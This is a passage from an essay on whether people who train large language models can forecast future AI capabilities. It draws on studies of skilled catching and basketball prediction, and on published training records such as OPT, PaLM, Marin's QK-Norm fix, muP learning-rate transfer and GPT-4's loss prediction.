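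Finally, nine students caught real balls while paying attention to their gaze, and after each throw picked one of seven descriptions of how it had moved. On the catch nearest to eye level, the film showed every student's gaze rising throughout. One student chose the right description, six thought their gaze had risen and then stayed level, and two thought it had dropped sharply at the end. The better players were more confident without being more accurate, but only two of the nine counted as skilled, and the statistical test treated the group's 45 answers as if they came from 45 people. The mistakes about gaze are much better evidence, since they appeared in both experiments that tested this.

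Even the correct answers may not have come from skill. Reed and colleagues suspect that people picture the throw from the side and assume their gaze follows the ball up and down, which happens to be right for a ball that lands short. An engineer who correctly explains how a training run was rescued could likewise be relying on a textbook picture that fits the case, rather than on anything she learned by rescuing runs.

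An intellectualist can reply that the catchers were wrong about their gaze but not about their way of catching. Each still knows, of the way she moves, "this is how I do it", and knows as the ball approaches that she should go back now. Stanley and Williamson never required her to describe the way she moves. This is a fair defence of their view, but such knowledge is of little use to a forecaster, who has to combine what she knows with other premises. Reed and colleagues note that the knowledge people use to catch or dodge thrown objects "can be used for little else". They think the brain stores it in the strengths of connections between nerve cells, in a form that people cannot freely combine with their other thoughts.

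### The patient H.M.

Both sides in the philosophical dispute cite the patient H.M. as support. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes of his brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could not form lasting memories of facts or events. Yet over ten trials he learned to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand and the pencil only in a mirror. Psychologists now distinguish the declarative memory H.M. had lost from the procedural memory he had kept.

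In *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science*, Schwartz and Drayson write that anti-intellectualists such as Michael Devitt equate declarative memory with knowledge of facts and procedural memory with know-how, and conclude that people can have know-how without knowing facts. Stanley replied that procedural memory may also contain propositions about ways of performing actions. Later, he and John Krakauer used findings from patients with memory disorders to argue that skill requires knowledge of facts. Schwartz and Drayson object that intellectualists accept such findings when these support their view but reinterpret them otherwise.

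We can leave the dispute open when we consider forecasting. H.M.'s case shows that practice can improve someone's performance without teaching him any general truths he could later state.

### Foretelling a free throw

Other skills do help people predict what is about to happen. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues tested ten players from the Italian professional league, ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. Each person watched 120 clips of a professional taking free throws, half of which went in, and pressed a key for "in", "out" or "I don't know" after each clip. The clips lasted from 426 to 1,623 milliseconds. The ball left the thrower's hand at 781 milliseconds, so the shorter clips showed only his movements before the release.

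| Group | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct when they gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Students | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

The coaches and journalists spent about as many hours a week watching basketball as the players spent training, and had done so for years, but they were hardly more accurate than the students. They gave a verdict more often, and their extra verdicts were mostly wrong. (The difference in wrong answers between these two groups narrowly missed statistical significance.)

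The players gave more correct answers than "don't knows" once a clip lasted longer than 568 milliseconds, when the ball was still in the thrower's hand. The students did so only once the clip reached the release. This suggests that the players were basing their predictions on the thrower's body. His knee and wrist moved slightly differently in throws that missed, and at the moment of release only the angle of his little finger differed.

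In another experiment, Aglioti and colleagues sent magnetic pulses into the viewers' motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, and measured how strongly their muscles responded. Basketball films raised the response in both players and watchers, but only the players' response differed between misses and scores, and only in a hand muscle at the moment of release. This fits the idea that players judge a throw partly with the motor system they use to make one, though it was a single difference among many comparisons.

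This study is good evidence for the weak reading of the builder's inference, that a builder's forecast deserves more weight than the forecast of someone equally informed who has never built anything. Everyone saw the same clips, and people who play the game did better than people who only watch it. But each group had only ten people, the watchers were on average nine years older, and the players may have been unusually good at reading body movements before they took up the game.

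The coaches had stopped playing about nine years earlier on average. If playing gives people this ability, the ability may fade after they stop, which would matter for research directors who no longer run training jobs. This is only a possibility, because the group was mixed and included only five coaches.

The advantage may also be limited to the best players. In *The effects of sport expertise and shot results on basketball players' action*, Li and Feng (2020) gave a similar task to 30 college players, 28 recreational players and 30 men who were not athletes. Both groups of players beat the non-athletes only when they could see the ball falling towards the basket.

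Even the professionals were predicting the outcome of free throws, which they had taken thousands of times, and only about a second ahead. The viewers also saw films of soccer kicks, but they did not report their predictions, so that pressing a key would not disturb the muscle measurements. The experiment therefore does not show whether the players' advantage carries over even to another ball game. The engineer makes a prediction comparable to the players' when she glances at a colleague's loss curve and sees that the run is about to fail. Forecasting what models will do in five years is more like predicting how basketball would change if the league raised the basket by a metre.

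### Predicting one's own shots

We might expect people to predict their own performance best, since they can feel what they are doing. Junge-Bornholt, Wachsmann and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome prediction abilities of basketball players shooting free throws*, asked 19 experienced players to take 500 free throws each. On every second throw, goggles went dark as the ball left the player's hand, and noise in his headphones hid the sound of it landing. He then had to call "hit" or "miss". The players made 63% of their throws.

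A player who scores often and usually calls "hit" will often be right by chance, so the researchers allowed for this. If h is the share of throws that go in and s is the share that a player calls "hit", his chance of being right without any information about the particular throw is

C = hs + (1 − h)(1 − s)

If P is the share of predictions a player gets right and C is the share he would get right by chance, his prediction score is (P − C) / (1 − C), which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction. The players averaged 0.13, so they predicted their throws only a little better than chance.

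A player with the group's average values would call "hit" after about 69% of the throws that go in and 56% of those that miss, so he would be right about 60% of the time. If he always called "hit", he would be right 63% of the time. The feeling in his arm gives him real information about each throw, but he would predict better by ignoring it and relying on his average.

The better shooters did not predict better. The correlation between shooting and prediction was −0.16, though with 19 players the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.3. Junge-Bornholt and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which more skilled players did predict better. In their own study, the better shooters called "hit" more readily. Someone who usually scores has good reason to guess "hit" when in doubt, so this is not necessarily overconfidence.

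*The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* cites better evidence of a bias from an earlier experiment, in which players leaned towards predicting success for their own throws but not for other people's. In another study it mentions, expert players judged their own missed shots less accurately than novices did. So an engineer whose runs usually succeed would look like a good forecaster if she kept predicting success, even if she never predicted a failure, and we should therefore look at how often she foresaw one.

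### When intuition deserves trust

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that trusting an expert's intuition requires a situation with regular cues to what will happen and an expert who has practiced with feedback. The professional basketball players met both conditions, because the angle of a wrist is a regular cue and they see the result of every throw within seconds.

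Catchers meet the conditions for catching, but not for describing their gaze. A catcher who drops the ball finds out at once, but one who is wrong about her gaze still catches the ball and never learns of her mistake. Feedback improves only the judgments whose errors it reveals. The coaches and journalists are harder to explain, because they had seen the same cues and results for years and still predicted no better than students. Perhaps they had seldom had to commit to a prediction before the ball left the thrower's hand. If so, learning to predict requires making predictions and having them corrected, as well as seeing results.

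In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) applied conditions of this kind to predictions of when AI will match human thinking. They drew on Kahneman and Klein and on earlier work by James Shanteau to list the features of tasks that experts do well. Experts do better, for example, at repetitive tasks than at unique ones, and at problems they can break into parts. The only clearly favourable feature of predicting when human-level AI will arrive was that people expect some errors. Armstrong and Sotala gave most weight to the lack of feedback. No such machine had ever existed, so most people who predicted its date would never find out how good their judgment was.

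Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet mistake. A column recording how each person had arrived at a prediction had been used as the record of who was an expert, so some people, including Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction but pointed out that it did not affect other evidence, including the psychological research on expertise. He is right, since the argument from missing feedback does not rely on the spreadsheet. But that argument only gives a reason to expect poor forecasts, and does not show how well practitioners have in fact forecast.

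Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that takes only hard work and money, which they call "grind", from progress that needs a new idea. Managers are often good at estimating how long grind will take, as long as they are not directly involved in the project. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Training another model with a known recipe is mostly grind. A new kind of system may depend on an idea nobody has had yet. If so, a builder's experience of how long things take is of little use.

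### Counting the feedback

Forecasters get far more feedback in some of the three ranges than in others. Suppose that over eight years the engineer has seen the forty jumps in the loss, eight new generations of models, and no system of a new kind. She wrote down a yes-or-no forecast before each result, and in every range she has a 70% chance of being right. An observer will accept that she is doing better than chance only if she reaches a score that someone tossing a coin would reach less than 5% of the time.

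| Range | Results in eight years | Correct forecasts needed | Her chance of reaching that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next run of a known recipe | 40 | 26 | 81% |
| The next generation of models | 8 | 7 | 26% |
| Systems of a new kind | 0 | No score possible | None |

A good forecaster can probably show an observer that she is good at predicting the next training run, but with only eight results for new generations of models, she would fail to show that she is good at predicting those about three times in four. Having so few results would also give her little chance to notice and improve if her judgment about new generations were poor.

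She could collect more results by asking fifty questions about each generation instead of one. But if the models improved faster than she expected, most of her answers might be wrong for the same reason, so they would teach her less than fifty separate results would. More frequent releases would help more.

Even the figure of forty is too high. The engineer never left a run alone after a jump, so she got no feedback on what would have happened without her remedy. And because her team judged the runs by their loss, the runs gave her no practice in predicting what the finished models could do.

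Nobody, whether or not they build models, can meet Kahneman and Klein's condition of practice with feedback when predicting a new kind of system. More time does not help, because the result comes only after people needed the forecast, and by the time there are enough such systems to learn from, they are no longer new. A builder may still be right about such a system, but her listeners would have to judge her reasons, because neither she nor they can have tested her intuition.

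Armstrong and Sotala recommend that experts break a large question into parts and make interim predictions they can check. They add that a simple formula built from an expert's own criteria often predicts better than the expert does. The engineer could take one ability the journalist cares about, such as building a payment site from scratch, and write down how often she expects the next model to succeed at it. When that model was finished, she could check her prediction and correct her forecast for the one after it.

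## The working rules of people who train large models

Practitioners get plenty of feedback on training runs, and some teams have published enough of their records for outsiders to see what they learn from it. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The company also released the full logbook of the day-to-day training, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. The logbook is 114 pages long, according to a forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*.

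### Keeping a run going

Much of the team's work had little to do with language. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, report that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and estimate more than 70 automatic ones. *OPT-175B*, a web page that draws on the team's records, estimates that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time.

When the loss diverged, the team, like the engineer in our example, went back to an earlier copy and lowered the learning rate. Programs that store numbers in a compact 16-bit format multiply the loss by a scaling factor so that small gradients don't round to zero, and they reduce the factor when numbers become too large to store. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor tended to collapse and the outputs of the model's last layer tended to grow. The team therefore restarted from copies in which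 the factor was still at least 1 and after which the outputs would shrink.

This rule is more precise than "go back to the last good copy" because it defines a good copy. But it relies on a correlation, and the team still had to experiment. They tried a simpler optimizer (the part of the program that turns gradients into parameter changes), but progress soon stalled. Resetting the scaling factor helped the run recover from some divergences but not others.

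One possible cause is that the planned learning rate was too high for the largest model. The team's peak rate fell from 0.0006 for their smallest model to 0.00008 for the one with 66 billion parameters, but rose to 0.00012 for the largest. The successful repairs can't settle this, because lowering the rate may also help a run recover from problems that have another cause.

### The PaLM repair

Google's report on PaLM, a still larger language model of 2022, describes a different remedy for a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss. The team restarted from a copy of the model saved shortly before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches of data, and the spike did not return. The team then tested the obvious explanation, that the skipped batches contained bad data, by training on the same batches from another starting point.

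| Starting point | Batches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before the spike | The original ones | Spike |
| Shortly before the spike | Later ones | No spike |
| A different saved copy | The original ones | No spike |

The combination of the data and the model's state caused the spike. The PaLM team changed the data and the starting point separately, so they learned more from their repair than the engineer did from hers.

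A team can apply the rule only after a spike has happened, and it lets them finish the run while losing a little data and computing time. It does not explain what about the model made ordinary batches harmful, so nobody could use it to predict the next spike or whether a larger model would have more of them.

Other teams have solved the problem without finding out even this much. The builders of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, first tried to train a model with 104 billion and failed repeatedly. For BLOOM they changed the number format, cleaned the data and added a normalization layer, and training went almost perfectly. In *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, a member of the team names the number format and the data as the likely main obstacles, but this is a guess, because the team made all three changes at once.

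### Testing everything and trusting instinct

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and trains some of its own, turned its experience into explicit advice in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The playbook describes how a team trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The team's main rules were to test everything and to change one thing at a time. They ran more than 100 trials, which together with debugging took about 161,000 processor-hours, compared with 276,000 for the main run.

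The team needed that discipline soon after the launch, when training slowed down. They suspected the hardware and saw no reason why the planned number of steps should matter. But that number caused the worst slowdowns, because one program was building an index that grew with it. After about a trillion tokens, they found a more serious problem. The loss was falling normally, but the model did worse on tests than a smaller predecessor had done at the same stage.

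The team had tested almost everything except the way the software split the model between processors. They trained a smaller model with and without the split, and the one with the split did worse. Each processor had used the same random seed to set the starting values of its share of the parameters, so the shares began with correlated values. They corrected the seeds and started the whole run again.

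This repair did produce a good explanation, because the team had isolated the cause. The explanation supports the general claim that the same mistake will harm other models split in the same way, but that claim is about a programming error. Hugging Face warns that even after many such runs, "each new run finds a fresh way to surprise you."

Yi Tay, who left Google to help found the start-up Reka, followed nearly the opposite rule. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup* (2024), he explains that Reka could not afford to test every choice on a series of ever larger models. His team instead made "Yolo" runs ("you only live once"), changing many things at once on instinct, and produced a strong 21-billion-parameter model after very few trials. He credits intuitions built up over years of training models, which the team used to rule out options not worth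 trying.

Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* also describes managing such runs well as a coveted skill. It is hard to tell how much of a team's success comes from skill, because teams whose gambles fail seldom write about them. If ten start-ups each had a one-in-five chance of succeeding by luck alone, there would be an 89% chance that at least one would succeed. Tay's team had built good models before, which makes pure luck less likely, though he writes that the runs "fortunately turned out well".

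Both methods can produce good models, but trainers learn different things from them. Hugging Face could trace its fault because it had tested nearly everything else. A successful Yolo run shows that a combination of choices works, but not which choices mattered.

### How recent runs avoid spikes

*Foundation Model Engineering* reports that by 2024 and 2025 leading teams had moved from repairing spikes to designing models that don't have them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens without going back to an earlier copy.

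Marin, a project that trains models in public, shows how a team learns to make this change. In 2025 it scaled a recipe that had worked for an 8-billion-parameter model up to 32 billion parameters. The larger model's loss had many more spikes. Some outside experts told the team that the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. Marin reports that the team was reassured at first because the loss recovered quickly and the model was learning far more per unit of computation than earlier ones. After 80,000 steps the spikes became unmanageable.

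| What the team tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Limiting the size of the gradient more strictly | Spikes continued |
| Limiting or skipping unusually large updates | Spikes continued, but may have been milder |
| Rebuilding the optimizer's record of past updates | A few thousand stable steps, then more spikes |
| Switching to another optimizer, Muon | A later spike, then a rising loss |
| Adding QK-Norm to the model | Spikes disappeared |

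QK-Norm changes how a model decides which earlier tokens to attend to. The model compares a list of numbers called a query, q, with a key k for each token, and gives that token a weight proportional to

exp(q·k / √d)

where d is the length of the lists. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1 in the exponent. They get 73% and 27% of the weight. If training makes the queries and keys three times as large, the scores become 18 and 9, and the first token gets 99.99%. A small change in the parameters can then move almost all the weight from one token to another. QK-Norm prevents this growth by rescaling each query and key to a standard size before comparing them.

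This is a plausible account of why the remedy worked, and the earlier failures support it, since a restart with a rebuilt optimizer had not been enough. But it does not show when a model needs QK-Norm. The team had considered using it from the start and decided against it, because their 8-billion-parameter model and a trial with 70 billion had both been stable without it. The planned model was between these two in size, and the team still predicted wrongly. Marin calls the decision "some hubris from our 8B experience". The team also notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger models without QK-Norm, so better settings might have worked just as well.

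A similar doubt remains about other models. The best available comparison in *QK-Norm* is for OLMo 2, an open model whose builders also moved its normalization layers, so it is hard to say which change did more to reduce the spikes.

In 2026 the company Arcee trained a much larger model, Trinity Large, on 17 trillion tokens without a spike, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Trinity Large is a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token to a few of its many parts, so it uses only 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The abstract of a talk by the team, AI Council's *Trinity*, describes such models as notoriously unstable. Among the team's decisions, it lists a new method of sharing work between the parts and a way of making batches more uniform. The model also has several kinds of normalization and control of attention. The team used the optimizer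 Muon, which had failed to rescue Marin's run, though Marin's team thought they had not had time to tune it properly. Arcee's first attempt to use Muon at scale had also gone wrong.

A run without spikes is a success, but when a team has taken so many precautions, the result doesn't show which of them were necessary. Theory has also lagged behind practice. Teams had been working around spikes for years when *Weight-norm criticality* (Li, Zhou and Xu, July 2026) proposed that some of them come from normalization combined with weight decay, a routine shrinking of the parameters.

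### Batch normalization

A technique can also come with an explanation that turns out to be wrong. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, of Google, introduced batch normalization, which made networks for recognising images faster to train. One such network reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which passes numbers on to the next. Batch normalization takes the values x that one unit produces for all the examples in a batch, and rescales them using their mean μ and variance σ²:

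x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the network learns γ and β. For example, the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a mean of 5 and a variance of 5, so they become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalization speeds up training by reducing what they called internal covariate shift, the change in each layer's inputs as the layers before it learn. Many practitioners adopted this explanation along with the technique.

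In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the original explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*. They put the shifting back by adding random noise, whose mean and variance changed at every step, to the normalized values. If the explanation were right, the benefit should have disappeared. But the noisy networks still trained faster than networks without batch normalization, even though their layers' inputs were less stable. The researchers also measured how much updates to earlier layers changed the gradients in later ones, and found that batch normalization did not reliably reduce this change.

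They proposed instead that it makes the loss smoother. The gradient then changes less abruptly between steps, so larger steps are safe. They supported this with measurements and with mathematical results for simplified cases. Other ways of rescaling the values gave similar benefits, which also suggests that fixing the mean and variance was not the essential point.

Engineers who used batch normalization did not have to change anything, because their rule worked as well in 2018 as it had in 2015. But an engineer who used the 2015 explanation to predict the noise's effect would have been wrong, even after years of success with the technique. She had never had to predict such a case in her work, so she had had no chance to discover the mistake.

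### Alchemy and the steam engine

Ali Rahimi had used batch normalization as an example a few months before this experiment. In December 2017 he and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In the talk they had prepared, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. He accepted that its methods could work, as some of the alchemists' methods had. Alchemists had made real advances in metallurgy, dyeing and glass-making, but they had also believed that they could turn base metals into gold. He was happy to fly in aeroplanes he barely understood, but he objected to a field using tools no one understood for purposes such as health care, and he asked for simple experiments that would show why those tools worked.

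Yann LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that engineering often comes before theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He added that researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked, because other methods had better theoretical guarantees.

The history of the steam engine supports LeCun's view that engineering can come before theory. It would have been a mistake for engineers to wait for a theory, since Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712 and James Watt patented his separate condenser in 1769, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the work that founded thermodynamics until 1824.

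But the theory gave people something that a century of building engines had not. It set a limit on all heat engines, including those nobody had built. In its later form, with temperatures measured from absolute zero, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

An engine that takes in heat from steam at 100°C and gives off heat at 40°C can never convert more than about 16% of that heat into work. With steam at 180°C, the limit rises to 31%. Watt's rule of condensing the steam in a separate vessel made engines better, but nobody could have derived these figures from it. Watt opposed high-pressure steam because he thought it dangerous, with some reason, since boilers did explode. Other engineers made it practical around 1800. LeCun's reply is a good one for someone who wants a better engine, but the example favours Rahimi if the aim is to know what later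 engines will be able to do.

### Understanding without explanation

In *Deep Learning as Method-Learning*, Kieval and Westerblad argue that scientists who build deep-learning models (neural networks with many layers) have a *pragmatic understanding* of them. This understanding consists of methodological principles that guide the scientists' choices, and it neither depends on explanation nor reduces to it. People acquire such principles by working successfully and then examining what their successes have in common, and they may rely on some of them without being fully aware of it. Kieval and Westerblad use this idea to answer the worry that deep learning is a "kludge", a contraption that works up to some unknown point for reasons no one understands.

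Their example is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. At one stage the model estimates the distance between each pair of amino acids. Among any three amino acids, no distance can exceed the sum of the other two, so distances of 3, 4 and 10 are impossible. DeepMind's researchers designed part of the network to consider amino acids in groups of three, which steers it towards consistent estimates.

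The example shows convincingly that the designers were not choosing at random. It also shows that they knew a general truth about geometry, one that holds for every protein, including those nobody has examined. But their knowledge of networks was closer to a rule that any constraint known to hold for every correct answer should be built into the design. Kieval and Westerblad also had to reconstruct the reasoning from a finished design, and Hugging Face cautions that published reports show what worked and make decisions look obvious in hindsight.

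Kieval and Westerblad borrow a slogan from the philosopher Fred Dretske, that scientists understand things because they know how to build them. Dretske's own title, "If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works", makes the ability to build a thing necessary for understanding it. It doesn't follow that everyone who can build a thing knows how it works. The builder's inference depends on an even stronger claim, that the builder knows what later versions will do.

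Most of the principles in the training records are technological rules in Bunge's sense, which work or fail but are not true or false. An engineer can easily turn a rule such as "If the loss keeps spiking, add QK-Norm" into the proposition "QK-Norm stops loss spikes". The proposition is general in form, but she can't yet say which models it holds for. Published findings have the same weakness. Other researchers had recommended making a quarter of a model's training data computer code, because they found that this also improved its reasoning and general knowledge. When Hugging Face tried a quarter, the model's scores on several English tests fell markedly, and using a tenth didn't improve them.

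Some working rules look like general predictions about models that do not exist yet. Hugging Face maintains in its training playbook that a team can confidently rule out a change for a large model if it hurts a small one, whereas a change that helps a small model needs a longer trial. This is useful for planning the next run. But Hugging Face also mentions in the playbook that training on scientific papers can hurt performance, especially in smaller models. If so, a small trial could lead a team to reject data that would not have harmed a larger model. The rule is better read as advice about where to spend a limited budget, and it may be excellent advice even if it has exceptions.

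Training large models rarely requires anyone to look far ahead. Interconnects describes language modelling as work on the next model or perhaps the next two, and recommends leaving long-term ideas to separate research teams.

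## Working rules that became tested laws, and where those laws stop

Most of the rules in the training records are instructions for what to do when a run goes wrong, and several of the repairs remain unexplained. But in a few cases, researchers have restated a working rule as a law about how one quantity changes with another and tested it on models much larger than the ones they learned it from. These cases are the best evidence that skill at training models can yield knowledge of systems nobody has built yet.

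### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

Practitioners have long guessed a large model's learning rate from a small one's, with mixed results. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) explains why the guess tends to fail and how to correct it.

A model's width is the number of values that each layer passes on to the next. In a layer of width n, a unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

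y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Before training, the weights are random, so many of the terms cancel. If a typical weight is about 1/√n in size, the sum is about equally large at every width. Training's changes to the weights don't cancel, because the optimizer moves each weight in the direction that pushes y the right way. Adam, a widely used optimizer, changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, so if the inputs are about 1 in size, a single step changes y by about nη.

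| Width | Learning rate | Change in y after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.004 | About 1 |
| 4,096 | 0.004 | About 16 |
| 4,096 | 0.00025 | About 1 |

If 0.004 is the best learning rate for the narrow model, it moves the wide model's values sixteen times too far. Dividing the rate by sixteen corrects this. But the first layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, changes by the same amount per step at any width, so it would hardly learn if an engineer lowered the rate for the whole model.

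Yang and colleagues therefore use the Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP, which has a separate rule for each kind of layer. With Adam, the learning rate is inversely proportional to width in the middle and final layers but stays the same in the first. μP also changes the final layer's starting weights and the scaling of attention scores. An engineer can then find the best base learning rate on a narrow model and copy it to a wide one.

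They first tried this on translation. When they tuned a model with 4 million parameters and copied its settings in the usual way to one with 40 million, training diverged. With μP, the copied settings did slightly better than those they found by tuning the larger model directly using the same amount of computation.

They then tuned a model of width 256, with about 40 million parameters, and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 of width 4,096, with 6.7 billion. The tuning used 7% as much compute as the large run. The large model did better than OpenAI's published model of that size and about as well as one twice as large. This comparison is less clean than the one on translation, because the large run diverged so often that the researchers switched to a more precise number format. They also found later that the model they had retrained for comparison used a different kind of attention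 by mistake. The copied rate clearly worked at 168 times the size, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from it.

Copying settings from a small model to a large one is useful only if the models differ in other ways, since otherwise nobody would need the large one. Yang and colleagues conclude that the best settings must stop changing at a modest width while the model itself keeps improving, which they call a theoretical puzzle. This also limits the law's use in forecasting, because an engineer can find the right learning rate for a large model by using a small one without learning how good the large model will be.

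### Where copying the rate fails

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) defines the learning rate as transferring if the best base rate settles at a fixed value above zero as the width grows. According to that paper, nobody had formally proved that this happens in networks with several layers, and the rule had rested on experiments and informal arguments. Even if the best rate settles, that may not be enough. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) gives an example of a simple network whose best rate settles, but the loss from copying the rate shrinks no faster than the gap between a narrow network and a very wide one.

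The argument for μP assumes that weight changes add up while the weights largely cancel. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues measured both effects while training language models and found that the assumption holds only briefly at the start (*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, 2025). After that, wide and narrow models need equally large changes relative to their weights.

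They traced the success of copied rates to weight decay. In the standard version, each step shrinks the weights by multiplying them by 1 − ηλ, where λ sets the strength of the decay. After a while, the size of each update relative to the weights becomes proportional to

√(ηλ)

If the width grows sixteenfold and μP divides η by sixteen, relative updates shrink to a quarter of their size. If the engineer also multiplies λ by sixteen, the updates stay the same size. Several teams had already found by trial that learning rates transfer better when λ is scaled too, and Kosson and colleagues confirmed it on a model with 1 billion parameters. In the version that works best, then, the larger λ soon cancels the scaling that the theory prescribes. Kosson and colleagues argue that μP mainly gives training a gentler start, and that a longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises slowly from a low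 value, can replace most of μP's scaling.

As with batch normalization, practitioners had a useful rule and a doubtful explanation. But this explanation made a definite claim about certain quantities, and other researchers found the mistake by measuring those quantities during training.

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared an extended form of μP with a simpler method, in which they found the best learning rates for mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted a formula to them. According to the formula, doubling a model's size lowers the best rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%. They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the fitted rate gave better scores on tests of general knowledge than the rate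 they copied with μP. Other teams might extend μP differently, so this result does not refute every version of it. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), for example, reports using a different extension for a model with 7.2 billion parameters, though it warns that rates found on very small models can be suboptimal.

### Predicting an instability

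Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, asked whether engineers could study the failures of large models without large training runs. They found that small models fail in the same ways when the learning rate is high enough. Without QK-Norm, which Marin added to stop its loss spikes, larger models become unstable at lower learning rates. A small model trained at a high learning rate can therefore show what will happen to a large model at an ordinary one. The remedies that had worked on large models also worked on small ones.

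To forecast whether a larger model would diverge, the researchers recorded the largest attention score in each model early in training. Every run in which this score exceeded 10,000 had diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve relating the score to the number of parameters. At a rate of 0.01, none of their models had scored above 10,000, but the curve passed that value at the next size up, 4.8 billion parameters. They trained a model of that size and it diverged, with a largest score close to the one they had predicted.

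Unlike the engineer's forty rescues, Wortsman and colleagues' curve links small models to a larger one, and they tested that link with a large run. They also looked for a mechanism, much as Steel recommends. When they forced the attention scores of a 10-million-parameter model up to about 10,000, it predicted text worse than a model without attention.

They used the same approach to find a previously unreported problem. Adam adds a tiny constant, usually 0.00000001, to its divisor to avoid dividing by zero. As models grew, their gradients shrank towards this constant, which would eventually make the updates too small. Reducing the constant improved the loss of a model with 4.8 billion parameters.

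Marin had judged its recipe by whether earlier models had been stable, a yes-or-no result that gives no warning until something fails. A rising attention score can warn of trouble while every run is still succeeding. It is unclear whether this would have helped Marin, because Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, not sudden spikes. Their law therefore doesn't cover the PaLM team's spikes or the engineer's jumps.

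### Predicting the loss

The best-known forecast of this kind concerns GPT-4. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company describes how it predicted the model's final loss with the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the amount of computation, b is negative and c is the loss that would remain however much computation the company used. It estimated a, b and c from runs that used the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using its early results, and reports that it was highly accurate, though it gives no percentage.

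With invented figures, suppose that three small runs use a millionth, a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the large run's computation and reach losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. These fit a curve with c = 1, on which the rest of the loss falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase in computation. Four more increases give a forecast of

1 + 1.28 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 1.52

If the third run had reached 2.27, the same calculation would give 1.43. An error of 0.01 in one small run would change the forecast by 0.09, so forecasters need careful measurements and preferably more than three runs.

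Others have since published such forecasts in advance. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the project registered a prediction for a run with 25 billion parameters and came within 0.2% of the final loss, using a three-hundredth of the computation. Percy Liang's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) describes the same project's forecast for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters. The team predicted a loss of 2.252. According to a summary published with the post, the actual loss was lower, which is good for the model's users but still an error in the forecast.

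The numbers in the formula depend on how the model is trained. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares a standard recipe with one in which the model grows during training, and finds that the loss falls at a different rate in each. A curve fitted to the growing models correctly predicted a run with eight times as much computation. Forecasts from the standard recipe's curve would have been increasingly wrong as the models grew.

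### From loss to abilities

The journalist wants to know what models will be able to do, and that can change abruptly even when the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its chance at each step rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the task rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Someone who tested the weakest model a hundred times would probably see no successes, and so would have nothing to fit a curve to.

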